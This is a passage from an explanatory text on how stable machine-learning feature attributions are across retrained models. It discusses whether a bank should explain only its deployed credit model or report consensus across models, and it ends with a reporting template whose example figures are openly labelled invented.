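SmoothGrad scores much higher than the other methods on two of the three datasets, but the old and new networks started from the same initial weights. When Ley and colleagues changed the initial weights on HELOC, SmoothGrad scored only 0.65 on the corresponding measure of agreement. Their networks also had a different design and no weight decay, so the initial weights may not explain the whole gap. The three-dataset comparison also doesn't separate the effect of retraining from the sampling noise in LIME and Kernel SHAP, which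 would lower their scores.

Reusing the initial weights is reasonable if the aim is to give customers consistent reasons over time. It doesn't make those reasons less arbitrary, because a bank that had started with another seed could have given different reasons just as consistently.

### Should disagreement between models be removed?

Hancox-Li (2020) argues in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations* that explanations should be robust to the extent that we want them to capture real patterns in the world, and that how much such patterns matter depends on the context. They clearly matter in Chen and colleagues' search for genes that affect a cancer's response to drugs, because the search is about the disease rather than the model.

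On this view, researchers should compare many models, preferably of different kinds, and report only the findings that hold across them. Partial orders and ranges of scores suit this purpose. Agreement isn't proof, however, because all the models may rely on the same misleading feature, such as the ink marks around suspicious moles.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a deployed model should describe that model alone. If a bank rejects an applicant with the model 2·x1, averaging its explanation with that of 2·x2 would attribute part of the decision to x2, which the bank's model didn't use. Removing disagreement between models could even hide discrimination. If the deployed model penalises applicants for their race but other accurate models don't, race may drop out of the partial order even though it affected the decision.

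This view requires the bank to explain the exact version of the model that made the decision, with enough samples to make reruns agree. The bank shouldn't replace that explanation with an average or a consensus.

Both positions are right about the question they address, but the second leaves out that the bank chose one model from many, possibly by a random seed, and that the reason might have been different under another model. An applicant may want to know this. Hancox-Li warns that explanations that aren't robust can create a moral hazard in some contexts. For example, a lender could choose, among equally accurate models, the one whose explanations look least objectionable. The best practice for individual decisions is therefore to give the deployed model's explanation and state separately how often the main reason would differ under other good models.

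Deploying an ensemble reduces the conflict between the two aims, because the ensemble's explanation describes the system that makes the decision and changes less when the bank retrains. An ensemble requires more computation, and the bank still can't claim that the explanation would hold for other kinds of model.

### A reporting template

A report on the stability of explanations should let readers separate the three kinds of difference and compare the agreement with what would be expected by chance. It should also state how often the top feature changes, because correlations and distances can hide this. The template counts pairs of models so readers can compare studies with different numbers of models. The figures in the last column are invented.

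| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the explanations describe one deployed model or patterns in the data | Main reasons given by a deployed credit model |
| Models | Number and kind, what varied between them, and evidence that they differ | 40 networks of one design, different seeds, same training data; at least two networks disagree on 6% of applicants |
| Tolerance | The threshold, the data used to check it, and how many models passed | Accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the best on 5,000 held-out records; 36 passed |
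| Inputs | How many, how chosen, and which class or score the method explained | 500 random applicants, including disputed ones; predicted risk of default |
| Runs | Settings of the method, number of runs per model, and what the runs shared | Kernel SHAP with all coalitions, 500 background rows, five runs per network; same five background samples for every network |
| Measures | At least one based on ranks and one based on scores, for reruns and for different models, with intervals from resampling models | Average top-three overlap 0.95 between reruns and 0.71 between networks; Euclidean distances reported alongside |
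| Chance baseline | Agreement between explanations of different inputs | Top-three overlap 0.50, so the corrected agreement between networks is 0.42 |
| Changes in the top feature | Share of pairs in which it differs, for reruns and for different models | 3% of reruns on one network, 22% of pairs of networks |
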